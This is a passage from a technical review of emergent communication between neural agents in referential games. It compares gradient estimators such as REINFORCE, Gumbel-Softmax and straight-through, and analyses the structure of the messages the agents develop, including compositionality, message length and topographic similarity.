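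The listener normally looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each symbol. At temperature 1, it receives a mixture of 27 percent of a's vector, 54 percent of b's and 19 percent of c's. In *EGG*, a toolkit by Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), the speaker also receives this mixture before it produces its next symbol. Every step from the speaker's parameters to the loss is smooth, so each backpropagation pass can update both agents.

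This gives the speaker much more detailed feedback than a reward does. Backpropagation through the listener calculates how the loss would change if each symbol in the vocabulary had slightly more weight at each position, including symbols that were not chosen. With 4,035 symbols and 15 positions, the speaker gets about 60,000 numbers per message, compared with one under REINFORCE. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) say they chose a Gumbel-Softmax method over REINFORCE because of this richer signal.

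### Why blended messages fail at test time

A blend can carry more information than a symbol. In the earlier game with four coloured shapes, a speaker limited to one symbol from {a, b} could win no more than 50 percent of the time when the listener saw all four. A speaker that can send blends could put a weight of 0.05 on b for the red circle, 0.35 for the red square, 0.65 for the blue circle and 0.95 for the blue square. A listener that has learned to read these weights could win nearly every round. Gumbel noise distorts the weights somewhat, but at high temperatures a speaker can make the noise negligible by making its logits larger.

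If the researchers then require whole symbols, both red shapes become "a" and both blue shapes become "b". The success rate falls back to 50 percent at best, because the agents have learned a code that depends on information the real channel can't carry.

Even a code that survives rounding may be hard for the listener to read. The listener updates its state after each symbol, so small differences between a blend and a whole symbol can build up over a message. Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20 percent when they switched from blends in training to whole symbols in testing. Lowering the temperature during training reduces the mismatch. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero. In one experiment they stopped at 0.5.

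Some researchers do not require messages to be made of symbols. *CtD* (2026) compares continuous messages, which make training easy but rule out a discrete language, with Gumbel-Softmax messages and with quantised messages, in which a differentiable form of rounding turns a continuous vector into a discrete one. For corpus transfer, however, the speaker must eventually produce a sequence of tokens that a language model can read.

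### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax uses whole symbols in training as well. The program calculates the blend but sends the listener only the winning symbol, and the loss is calculated from the listener's output. In the backward pass, the program treats that symbol as if it had been the blend, so the gradient can reach the speaker. In the example at temperature 1, the listener reads b alone, while the speaker's update uses the slopes of the softmax at (0.27, 0.54, 0.19). Speaker and listener therefore train with the same kind of message they will use in testing and cannot come to rely on fractional weights.

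Bengio and colleagues named the straight-through estimator in 2013 and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version passed the gradient through a hard yes-or-no threshold as if the threshold were not there. They noted that the resulting gradient estimate was clearly biased, meaning wrong on average. It would have the right sign for a single layer of units, but they could not guarantee this when the gradient passed through more layers.

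An example shows how the estimated gradient can have the wrong sign. The speaker again sends a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3. Let x be the weight on b in what the listener reads, so x is 0 for a and 1 for b, and let the listener's loss be (x − 0.4)². The loss is 0.16 for a and 0.36 for b, so the speaker should send b less often. The true gradient of the average loss with respect to b's logit is 0.21 × (0.36 − 0.16) = 0.042, which is positive, so training on it would correctly lower the logit.

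The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss at whichever symbol the speaker sent, rather than comparing the two losses. The slope is −0.8 at a and 1.2 at b. The speaker sends a more often, so the average slope is 0.7 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 1.2 = −0.2. If the backward pass uses the speaker's probabilities without any Gumbel noise, the average estimate is 0.21 × (−0.2) = −0.042, and training makes b, the worse symbol, more likely. This happens because mixing a little of b into a would lower the loss, but the speaker has to send one whole symbol.

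Gumbel noise reduces the error in this case. At temperature 1, the average estimate is about −0.016, which still has the wrong sign, but it approaches the correct 0.042 as the temperature falls towards zero. At very low temperatures, nearly all of the gradient comes from rounds in which a and b almost tie. Each wins half of those rounds, so the slopes at a and b count equally. Their average, 0.2, equals the difference in loss because the loss here is a parabola. With a more irregular loss, the average of the two slopes can differ from the true difference however low the temperature goes. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, likewise concludes that lowering the temperature does not generally remove the straight-through bias.

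Blended messages don't have this particular problem. As the temperature falls, the near-ties produce every blend between a and b, and the slopes of the loss across those blends add up to the full difference in loss between a and b. The ordinary Gumbel-Softmax gradient is therefore biased at any practical temperature, but the bias disappears as the temperature approaches zero. In *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) explain that the blended version gives an unbiased gradient, but for the loss the agents would have if they really used blends. The straight-through version uses the actual loss on discrete messages, but nobody has shown that its gradient is unbiased for any loss.

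A biased gradient can still train a speaker if it points roughly the right way. Havrylov and Titov tested this by moving their model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the straight-through direction and comparing the losses. After 400 updates, the direction was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99 percent of the time. Under certain conditions on the size of the updates, following such a direction is enough to reach a point where the true gradient is zero. These measurements make a systematic reversal like the one in the toy example unlikely in their game, but they don't guarantee that the resulting code will be good.

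### Trading bias against variance

Lowering the temperature makes a blend more like a symbol, but it also makes the gradient erratic. If a symbol has weight y, the slope of that weight with respect to the symbol's own logit is y(1 − y)/τ. In the three-symbol example, b's slope is 0.25 at temperature 1 and 0.39 at temperature 0.5. At 0.1 it is only about 0.009, because b already has nearly all the weight. If b's weight had been 0.5 at that temperature, the slope would have been 2.5, nearly 300 times as large. So at low temperatures, most rounds barely change the speaker and a few produce very large updates.

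With blended messages, a high temperature gives steadier gradients but increases the difference between training and testing. In the straight-through version, a high temperature doesn't increase that difference, because the temperature affects only the backward pass. Havrylov and Titov could therefore use a fairly high temperature, and found that 1.2 was the best fixed value between 0.5 and 2. They also used a small network to set the temperature from the speaker's state, which removed most of the need to search for a good value.

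Small biases in the gradient estimates may matter more in long messages, because each symbol affects the ones after it. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives an example from outside language. In a simulation with many random steps, Gumbel-Softmax estimates at temperature 1 were close to each other, but their average drifted further from the true gradient as the number of steps grew, so close agreement between estimates is not evidence that they are correct.

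Some newer estimators reduce the variance without increasing the bias. Many different draws of Gumbel noise lead to the same winning symbol, and the straight-through gradient depends on which draw occurred. Paulus and colleagues' method, Gumbel-Rao, averages this gradient over several draws that all produce the symbol the speaker sent. In theory this lowers the variance without changing the average estimate, and the listener does not have to read the message again. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, report that Gumbel-Rao is about three times slower than the simpler methods.

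Another estimator, ReinMax, reduces the bias instead. It adjusts the straight-through calculation so that the slopes at both ends count equally on average, which would give the correct 0.042 in the two-symbol example without a low temperature. However, its gradients are noisier. In an image model with discrete internal codes, Wang and Bui measured a gradient standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the plain straight-through estimator. Their variants combine ReinMax with Gumbel-Rao to reduce this noise.

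Gumbel-Softmax can also make REINFORCE less noisy. Wang and Bui describe an earlier method called REBAR, which uses the loss of a blended message as a baseline for the loss of the discrete one. The two losses tend to rise and fall together, so subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise. Extra terms correct for the bias that the blend would otherwise introduce.

### What each method requires

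| Method | Messages in training | What the program must be able to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Whole symbols | The reward for each message |
| Hybrid | Whole symbols | The loss, and its gradient for the listener's parameters |
| Gumbel-Softmax | Blends | The loss of a blended message, and its gradient for the message |
| Straight-through | Whole symbols | The loss of a whole symbol, and its gradient for the message |

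All four also need the gradient of the speaker's own probabilities. REINFORCE needs the least beyond that, so it could train a speaker whose listener was a person, or a program that returned only "right" or "wrong". It can also optimise accuracy directly. The other methods need a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, because accuracy changes only when the listener's top choice changes.

These requirements are easy to meet in most referential games, because both agents are neural networks running in the same program. Kharitonov and colleagues' toolkit lets researchers switch between REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax by changing the wrapper around each agent. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* uses the toolkit's Gumbel-Softmax version for its deliberately simple agents. Havrylov and Titov argue that when the whole game is differentiable, training the speaker with REINFORCE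 makes too little use of the information available about the listener.

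## What experiments show about the two training methods

In an early comparison on multi-symbol messages, the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax clearly outperformed REINFORCE. But REINFORCE has later done better in some small games, and a related, more stable method has trained speakers on much larger ones. A third approach, which rounds continuous messages, has beaten Gumbel-Softmax by wide margins, although the two were not always tested under the same conditions.

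### Havrylov and Titov's comparison

Havrylov and Titov trained their agents on about 74,000 COCO photographs and tested them on about 40,000 others. With 127 distractors, guessing would succeed 0.8 percent of the time. The speaker had a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols, and the researchers varied the maximum message length, up to 14 symbols.

They tuned both methods to some extent. For REINFORCE, they tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 in tenfold steps. For Gumbel-Softmax, they kept a standard learning rate of 0.001 and searched for the best temperature. They used the efficient hybrid version of REINFORCE, so random picks by the listener don't explain the result.

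REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge as the other method, and its agents were less successful at the game. It did better only when the maximum message length was one symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggest that an unbiased gradient may matter more than a steady one in this easier setting. It is also clear which symbol earned the reward when a message has only one.

Gumbel-Softmax needed fewer updates when messages were longer, even though far more messages were possible. REINFORCE showed no clear trend. This may be because a longer message gives the speaker more feedback through backpropagation with Gumbel-Softmax, but not with REINFORCE.

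The result depended on the straight-through estimator, which avoided the drop of up to 20 percent that ordinary blends caused at test time. Havrylov and Titov checked whether the estimator's biased gradient lay within 90 degrees of the true one, and it almost always did. This is a fairly weak test because a direction 80 degrees away would pass, yet a small step along it lowers the loss only 17 percent as much as an equal step along the true gradient. The faster training is better evidence that the bias did little harm.

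The factor of five probably depends on the settings. Havrylov and Titov's list of techniques for stabilising REINFORCE doesn't include an entropy bonus, and they averaged each update over only 128 rounds. Averaging over 5,120 rounds, as Chaabouni and colleagues did in 2019, would make the gradient's standard deviation about six times smaller. Larger batches also take more computation, so the method that needs fewer updates doesn't necessarily need less computation.

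### Later comparisons

In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (2017), Lee, Cho and colleagues also found that REINFORCE was much slower than Gumbel-Softmax in preliminary runs, but they gave no figures. Their speakers learned from human captions as well as from the game, so the result may not apply to agents that start with meaningless symbols.

Even the hybrid, which Chaabouni and colleagues preferred to Gumbel-Softmax and ordinary REINFORCE in their 2019 study, often failed. In the configurations they reported, an average of 25 out of 48 runs passed 99 percent accuracy, across all the learning rates and other settings they tried. The agents also learned reliably only when there were far more possible messages than inputs.

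That study's main finding about the language was that speakers gave their longest messages to the most frequent inputs. The same pattern appeared with the other two methods whenever training succeeded, so at least one property of an emergent language can stay the same when the estimator changes.

Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) made a newer comparison in *VQEL*. Their speakers sent four-symbol messages using a vocabulary of ten symbols, and the listener chose among 100 candidates at test time. The "Objects" in the first row are abstract items with four attributes, each with ten possible values. The next two datasets contain pictures of simple shapes, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

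| Dataset | Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78% | 51% |
| ShapeWorld | 82% | 86% |
| dSprites | 81% | 88% |
| CelebA | 90% | 93% |

REINFORCE won on all three image datasets but lost badly on Objects, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. Some runs found a workable code and others collapsed. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah attribute this to the inputs, which lack the gradual similarity that would let the speaker extend a message from one object to similar ones. But the inputs in the 2019 study also lacked this, and the hybrid did best there.

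Two other differences may matter. There are only as many possible messages (10⁴) as objects (10,000), and each update averaged over 32 rounds instead of 5,120.

The small channel might also explain why REINFORCE did well on images. Four choices among ten symbols are much easier to explore than 14 choices among 10,000, and Havrylov and Titov's one-symbol result is consistent with this explanation. A 2022 survey of methods by Vanneste and colleagues also found that none was best in every environment.

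### Policy gradients on large games

REINFORCE becomes less stable as games get harder, but there is an effective remedy. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained agents on ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million photographs, with messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The speaker learned from a reward of 1 or 0 through a policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, while the listener learned by backpropagation. The baseline was the expected reward, which part of the speaker's network predicted from the speaker's state before each symbol.

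Mean training accuracy reached 98.9 percent with 20 candidates but only 76.0 percent with 1,024, where the ten runs varied widely. To discourage rapid change, the researchers then added a copy of the speaker whose parameters are a moving average of the speaker's past parameters. The program penalises the speaker when its symbol probabilities diverge from the copy's.

The penalty uses a measure called KL divergence, which grows faster than the change in the speaker's choices. If the copy chooses each of two symbols half the time, the penalty for raising one symbol to 90 percent is around twenty times the penalty for raising it to 60 percent. This makes a few lucky rewards less likely to push the speaker into a new code that the listener would have to learn. With the penalty, mean accuracy was 99.8 percent with 20 candidates and 98.3 percent with 1,024.

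The study shows that a policy gradient can handle eight times as many distractors as Havrylov and Titov used, and most of the experiments took less than a day on a single graphics processor. It has no Gumbel-Softmax comparison, so it cannot show which method is better at this scale.

The study also shows that an easy test can hide differences between agents. Agents trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7 percent when choosing among 16, but they scored 87.4, 93.3 and 96.1 percent respectively when choosing among 1,024. A test with only a few distractors could likewise fail to detect a real difference between training methods.

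### Rounding continuous messages

REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax both train a speaker to choose symbols from a list. In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022) instead used a speaker that produces a vector of continuous numbers. The program scales each number to between 0 and 1 and rounds it to one of a fixed set of levels, producing what they call a quantised message.

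Accuracy was almost the same whether the program rounded the numbers only at test time or also during training, with a straight-through gradient. Rounding to the nearest of ten levels moves each number by at most about 0.05, so the listener receives nearly the same message as it would without rounding. Turning a Gumbel-Softmax blend into a single symbol can change the message much more.

The researchers tested the method on 10,000 abstract objects, again with four attributes of ten values each. These are the results for speakers that built their messages in six steps:

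| Candidates | Gumbel-Softmax accuracy | Quantised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 44.2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 15.2% | 100% |

On ImageNet photographs with 100 candidates, the best Gumbel-Softmax agents got 13 percent right and the best quantised agents got 96 percent. The study did not test REINFORCE. Its Gumbel-Softmax speakers trained with blends of symbols because the straight-through version did worse in preliminary tuning. Havrylov and Titov, however, had needed the straight-through version to avoid a large drop in performance at test time.

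These gaps are hard to interpret because the channels differ so much in size. In the table, a Gumbel-Softmax message contains six symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which gives a million possible messages. A quantised message contains six vectors of 100 digits, which gives 10^600. In a version where the Gumbel-Softmax speaker sent just one of 100 symbols, the agents identified 0.8 percent of targets among 10,000 candidates. But 100 messages can identify at most 100 objects, so no training method could have averaged more than 1 percent over the whole collection.

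Channel size is only part of the explanation, though. A million messages are enough to name 10,000 objects, and the six-symbol speaker sent 948 different messages for 1,000 test objects. The listener still failed to identify most of the test objects among all 10,000. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of using discrete symbols to train recurrent networks, which build and read messages step by step.

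A game with bank customers' questions gives a fairer comparison. The speaker saw a question, and the listener had to choose its topic from 77 options. Quantised messages of ten binary digits gave 91 percent accuracy with only 1,024 possible messages, while Gumbel-Softmax reached 46 percent with a million. However, the quantised speaker produced all ten digits at once, so it also avoided the difficulty of training a recurrent network.

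Long quantised messages would be awkward to use for corpus transfer. A language model would have to process the message for one picture as 600 digits, or treat each 100-digit vector as a word, in which case words would hardly ever repeat. Shorter messages might avoid this problem but lose some accuracy.

### Learning a vocabulary in self-play

Another form of rounding produces ordinary symbols. It replaces each vector the speaker produces with the closest one in a learned list, called a codebook, and uses that entry's position in the list as the symbol. Researchers can make the vocabulary as small as they want by limiting the length of the list.

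In VQEL, the speaker first plays the game alone. It describes an object, reads its own description and picks the object from a set of candidates. Since one agent does both jobs, it can read the codebook vectors directly, and the program copies the gradient from each codebook vector to the vector it replaced. An extra term in the loss keeps the speaker's vectors close to the codebook vectors that replace them. The speaker then plays with a separate listener that receives only the symbols. The researchers either freeze the speaker or continue to train it with REINFORCE.

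| Dataset | No self-play | Speaker self-play, then frozen | Speaker self-play, then REINFORCE | Self-play by both agents first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28% | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| ShapeWorld | 88% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| dSprites | 88% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| CelebA | 87% | 90% | 91% | 94% |

With speaker self-play and REINFORCE, VQEL beat both older methods on every dataset except CelebA, where ordinary REINFORCE scored 93 percent. When both agents practised alone first, VQEL beat the older methods on all four datasets. Further training with REINFORCE added only one or two points over freezing the speaker, so most of the language develops during self-play.

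The gain seems to require both the codebook and self-play. Without self-play, the codebook speaker did about as well as ordinary REINFORCE on the two shape datasets and worse on the other two. Self-play did not improve Gumbel-Softmax speakers. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah also varied the vocabulary from 10 to 100 symbols and the message length from 4 to 12 on ShapeWorld, and VQEL outperformed both older methods in every setting. Even the largest of these vocabularies is small compared with the 4,035 symbols that Yao and colleagues used for corpus transfer.

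Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov later tested a codebook in *CtD*. When agents had to convey one concept at a time, the codebook beat quantised messages, which beat Gumbel-Softmax. The agents learned from groups of pictures that the researchers had chosen to share a concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. When agents had to describe combinations of five attributes, the codebook scored 100 percent after training on these groups, but only 25 percent without it. Much of the codebook's success therefore depends on the grouping, which introduces human concepts that are not part of the basic referential game.

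### What researchers use now

Gumbel-Softmax is the usual choice for referential games. Carmeli and colleagues say it is popular because it trains both agents by backpropagation and is easier to work with than reinforcement learning. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* tested only Gumbel-Softmax because it was faster and more stable than REINFORCE, which was also available in the software.

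That software was based on EGG, Kharitonov and colleagues' toolkit, which *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) calls the most widely used in the field. The paper that introduced EGG doesn't compare the two methods' performance. Its worked example uses REINFORCE in a very small game, with ten symbols and messages at most two symbols long.

Some newer methods also use REINFORCE. A codebook speaker still needs a way to adapt to a separate listener, and VQEL uses REINFORCE for this.

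### The missing test of transfer

For corpus transfer, faster training helps only if it produces a better corpus or makes a larger experiment practical. The main transfer studies, by Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, both used Gumbel-Softmax. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* varied ten settings, including the temperature, over hundreds of runs and scored each language by how well it prepared a model for Danish, but it used the same estimator throughout. No published study appears to have measured how changing the estimator affects transfer.

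The same paper compares languages from agents trained in different ways. Yao and colleagues' language transferred far better than one from the large policy-gradient experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues. But Yao and colleagues' speaker had 4,035 symbols and the policy-gradient speaker had only 20, and the paper found that vocabularies in the thousands transfer best. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Gumbel-Softmax caused the difference.

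The training method could still affect transfer, because it affects which symbols the speaker uses. In Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah's experiments, REINFORCE speakers used on average 47 percent of their vocabulary on Objects, while straight-through speakers used 93 percent. The gap was smaller on the two shape datasets and absent on CelebA. Havrylov and Titov also found that symbol choices became more varied as messages grew longer, and did so faster with Gumbel-Softmax. Languages with more varied tokens tend to transfer better. But on all three image datasets, REINFORCE's messages left less uncertainty about what the speaker had seen, so it is hard to predict which method would produce the more useful corpus.

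A direct test would use the same images, vocabulary size and message length for both estimators. It would train several speakers with each estimator to similar accuracy, then pretrain a language model on each speaker's corpus. This need not take long. In the search for human-like languages, a typical full-size trial, including the game, the pretraining and the test on Danish, took 45 to 90 minutes.

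## What the messages encode and how far they resemble language

Agents can win the game without anything like human words, so researchers have searched the messages for word-like meanings. They have found traces of familiar categories, but also codes with no obvious human counterpart.

### One symbol at a time

In their 2016 experiments, Lazaridou and colleagues used photographs of 463 everyday things, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, both agents saw photographs of two different things, and the speaker sent a single symbol. After training with REINFORCE, the agents succeeded at least 99 percent of the time.

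The researchers tried two kinds of speaker. One had a built-in way of comparing the two images feature by feature, and the other was a general-purpose network without it. To find out whether the symbols had sensible meanings, the researchers sorted the 463 concepts into 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons, and separately grouped them by the symbol the speaker sent most often for each. They then measured purity, which is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. If one symbol covers cow, goat, horse and rifle, the three mammals count towards purity and the rifle doesn't.

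Purity tends to rise with the number of symbols, and it reaches 100 percent if every concept has its own symbol. The fair baseline is therefore the purity after randomly shuffling the symbols among the concepts.

| Speaker | Symbols available | Symbols used | Purity | Purity by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares images | 100 | 58 | 46% | 19% |
| Compares images | 10 | 10 | 35% | 17% |
| General-purpose | 100 | 2 | 21% | 6% |
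| General-purpose | 10 | 2 | 20% | 5% |

The general-purpose speaker's two symbols roughly separated living things from non-living ones. Its purity was low partly because two symbols can match at most two of the 20 categories.

However, a fixed division into living and non-living can't explain how two symbols led to 99 percent success. If the symbol depended only on whether the target was alive, the listener would have to guess whenever it saw two animals or two tools. Even if the images were split evenly between living and non-living, it would have to guess in half of the rounds, so success could not exceed 75 percent. The speaker must have been comparing the images, so its symbol meant something closer to "the more animal-like of these two" than to "animal". With 58 symbols, fixed meanings could in principle give 99 percent success.

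Lazaridou and colleagues then tried to stop the agents from relying on details of particular photographs by showing the speaker and listener different pictures of the same two things. For example, the speaker might see a Chihuahua where the listener saw a Boston terrier. The comparing speaker still succeeded in every test round, and the researchers report a small increase in purity, from 41 to 45 percent in the directly comparable runs with 100 symbols. But the speaker also used a few more symbols in those runs, and purity's margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points. With ten symbols, the margin rose from 17 to 19 points. These mixed results give little evidence that the meanings became more like human concepts.

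The last experiment tested whether people could understand the speaker, which alternated between playing the game and learning to label photographs with 100 English names, one for each symbol. When the target was one of the labelled things, the speaker sent the correct label 47 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. The researchers then trained it on a different collection of images and showed 298 pairs to people online, along with the English word for the speaker's symbol. Participants chose the correct picture 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

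Most of those pictures did not clearly show anything the speaker had learned to name. The speaker sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants picked the right image. The result suggests that agents can apply a borrowed vocabulary to new subjects. It doesn't show that people can read a language the agents invented themselves, because the labelling task supplied the English words.

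### Success on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, reran both versions of the game 100 times each with the comparing speaker. They tested whether the agents' internal representations preserved the similarities in the vision network's features, where two pictures of dogs, for instance, tend to be close together. They calculated the similarity of every pair of images for the speaker, the listener and the original features, then correlated the results.

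In successful runs with shared photographs, the agents came to represent the images in nearly the same way, but their representations matched what the pictures showed less closely. Similarities between images in the speaker's representations correlated at 0.98 with those in the listener's, but both correlated at only 0.33 with similarities in the original features. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original features and −0.27 in the speaker's representation, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

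The researchers also replaced the image features with random numbers and had the trained agents play on.

| Training | Test on shared photographs | Test on different photographs | Test on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Chance accuracy was 50 percent in every case. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and distractor in a pair of random inputs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99 percent of the time. A relative code would behave this way. If a symbol means "the one with more of this feature", it works for any two inputs, including meaningless ones.

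Success on noise shows that the agents can win without recognising objects. The feature they compare may still relate to something recognisable in real photographs, as the rough division between living and non-living things suggests. There is also less evidence for the game with different photographs, where only 19 of the 100 runs reached 80 percent success, compared with 96 in the other game. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* adds that studies of this kind usually take their features from a fixed vision network. These studies therefore show how the language relates to those features, not to the agents' own perception of an image.

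A speaker can use a relative code only if it sees the distractors. Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues hid them, so their speakers had to describe the target on its own. Such descriptions can still depend on the particular game. In 2018, Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents from raw pixels on scenes containing one coloured shape, without showing the speaker any distractors. With 19 distractors, the start of the message encoded the object's horizontal position and the end encoded its vertical position. With one distractor, the agents used only 13 messages, which were hard to interpret. When the two agents saw the object in different places, which made position useless, they used eight messages that mainly described colour. Accuracy was between 86 and 94 percent in all these settings, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the messages encoded different things.

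### When agents develop separate words

A language is compositional if the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, as "red square" follows from "red" and "square". Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested when agents would develop such a language. Their agents held dialogues about 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent had to find out two attributes of an object it could not see, such as its colour and shape. The other agent saw the object but was not told which two attributes its partner needed. They took turns sending one symbol at a time, for two rounds. The agents were trained on 80 percent of the objects.

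| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three versions reached 100 percent accuracy on familiar objects. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. This code generalised badly because new objects had no assigned pair.

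The agents had three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for one per attribute and one per value, but they used a code in which the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. Recognisable words appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory. One question symbol then meant "shape" and another meant "colour", and the answer 1 always meant "blue" in reply to the colour question.

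The last version changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The test was also small, with about 13 held-out objects and six possible questions for each, so the percentages amount to roughly 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78. The improvement is still large, and the experiment supports the main conclusion of Kottur and colleagues, that a compositional language is only one of several equally successful solutions and agents tend not to find it unless restrictions rule out the others.

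### Long messages for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf explained it as a way of saving effort. Chaabouni and colleagues tested the law in their 2019 game with 1,000 inputs, some much more common than others. The most common input came up 13 percent of the time, the second most common half as often, the third most common a third as often, and so on. The table gives average message lengths, weighted by how often each input or word occurs. The agents had 40 symbols and a maximum message length of 30.

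| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| Arabic words | 3.1 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.4 |

Without a penalty on length, nearly all messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common inputs had the longest ones. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers did not tend to produce long messages. When untrained listeners were given messages from several codes, their internal states differed most across the trained agents' messages, which would make those messages the easiest to tell apart. Long messages therefore help the listener, and the speaker isn't penalized for sending them.

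The researchers then penalised message length by training the agents to minimise the loss plus 0.5 times the number of symbols in the message. The agents now used shorter messages for common inputs. The penalty also slowed training and caused more runs to fail, and a high enough penalty prevented the agents from learning to communicate at all.

Oddly, the agents also had a strong tendency to repeat the same symbol many times in a row. Some results did not hold for larger vocabularies. With 1,000 symbols, almost every message ran to the maximum length, and length was not significantly related to frequency. For the large vocabularies used in corpus transfer, it is safer to conclude only that messages are long unless training penalizes length.

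### Symbols that depend on position

Some codes look more orderly. Havrylov and Titov examined messages of up to five symbols from their agents. The pictures they sampled showed animals when symbol 5747 came first in the message, but had no obvious category in common when it came third. Messages beginning 5747 5747 7125 went with a particular type of bear. They saw a similar pattern in messages about food.

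This is a prefix code, in which each symbol narrows down the category set by the symbols before it. It could help with unfamiliar images, because the message for a new picture of a bear could start with the same symbols as the messages for other bears. In English, by contrast, "bear" means much the same thing at the start of a sentence as at the end.

Havrylov and Titov inspected only a small sample of messages and did not count how often the pattern held. The 2018 study by Lazaridou and colleagues measured a similar pattern in a game where the agents saw lists of attributes instead of images. Among messages of up to ten symbols, 32 percent of those for mammals began with the same two symbols. The figure was 36 percent for vehicles, with a different pair, and only 11 percent for tools.

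Havrylov and Titov also tested how much each symbol mattered. They removed the symbols of a message one at a time and recorded the largest drop in the probability the listener gave the target. The drop averaged 0.193 for the agents' messages and 0.287 for human captions, which a separate listener had learned to read. They suggest that the agents' symbols are more like letters or syllables than words, because the information is spread more evenly among them. The comparison is rough, since the agents found the target 96 percent of the time and the listener that read captions only 53 percent.

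### Measuring structure

Topographic similarity is a common measure of structure in emergent languages. It is high when similar inputs receive similar messages. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of inputs, for example by counting the attributes that differ.
2. Measure the distance between the corresponding messages. The usual choice is edit distance, the smallest number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.
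3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares the rank order of the distances. The maximum is 1.

The four coloured shapes in the earlier example form six pairs. The systematic code assigned aa, ab, ba and bb to the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, in that order, and the mixed code assigned them aa, bb, ab and ba.

| Pair of pictures | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, systematic code | Edit distance, mixed code |
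|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The systematic code scores 1 and the mixed code scores −0.5. Of the 24 possible codes that give each picture its own message, the eight that use one symbol for colour and one for shape score 1. The other 16 score −0.5, so a code chosen at random from the 24 would score 0 on average.

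The mixed code's negative score is a little misleading, because its first symbol always gives the shape. Topographic similarity measures whether similar inputs get similar messages, so a language can score low even if it contains a perfectly reliable word. The score also depends on which attributes and distance measures the researcher chooses.

In the 2018 experiments with lists of attributes, the score was 0.13 when messages could have at most two symbols, 0.16 with a maximum of five, and 0.26 with a maximum of ten. These values are well below 1, and part of the structure may not come from the game. Lazaridou and colleagues found that untrained networks also produced somewhat similar messages for similar objects, because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A higher score also may not make a language more useful for pretraining.

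### Do compositional codes generalise better?

Compositional languages should in principle generalise to new objects. A speaker with separate words for colours and shapes can describe a green triangle even if it has never seen one, whereas a speaker with a separate name for every object can't. The results of Kottur and colleagues fit this argument.

The 2018 results are consistent with this. As the maximum message length rose from two symbols to ten, topographic similarity doubled and accuracy on unfamiliar concepts rose from 74 to 82 percent. With the ten-symbol limit, 98 percent of the speaker's messages for unfamiliar concepts were new since training, yet the listener could usually interpret them. However, longer messages also allow finer distinctions, which could have raised accuracy even without compositionality.

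The same study contains an apparent counterexample, but it comes from an easy test. In the raw-pixel game with one distractor, the agents scored 93.4 percent on new images, although their messages had a topographic similarity of only 0.006. The new images showed the same colours and shapes as the training images, and a speaker that sorted all the images evenly into 13 groups could win 96 percent of rounds.

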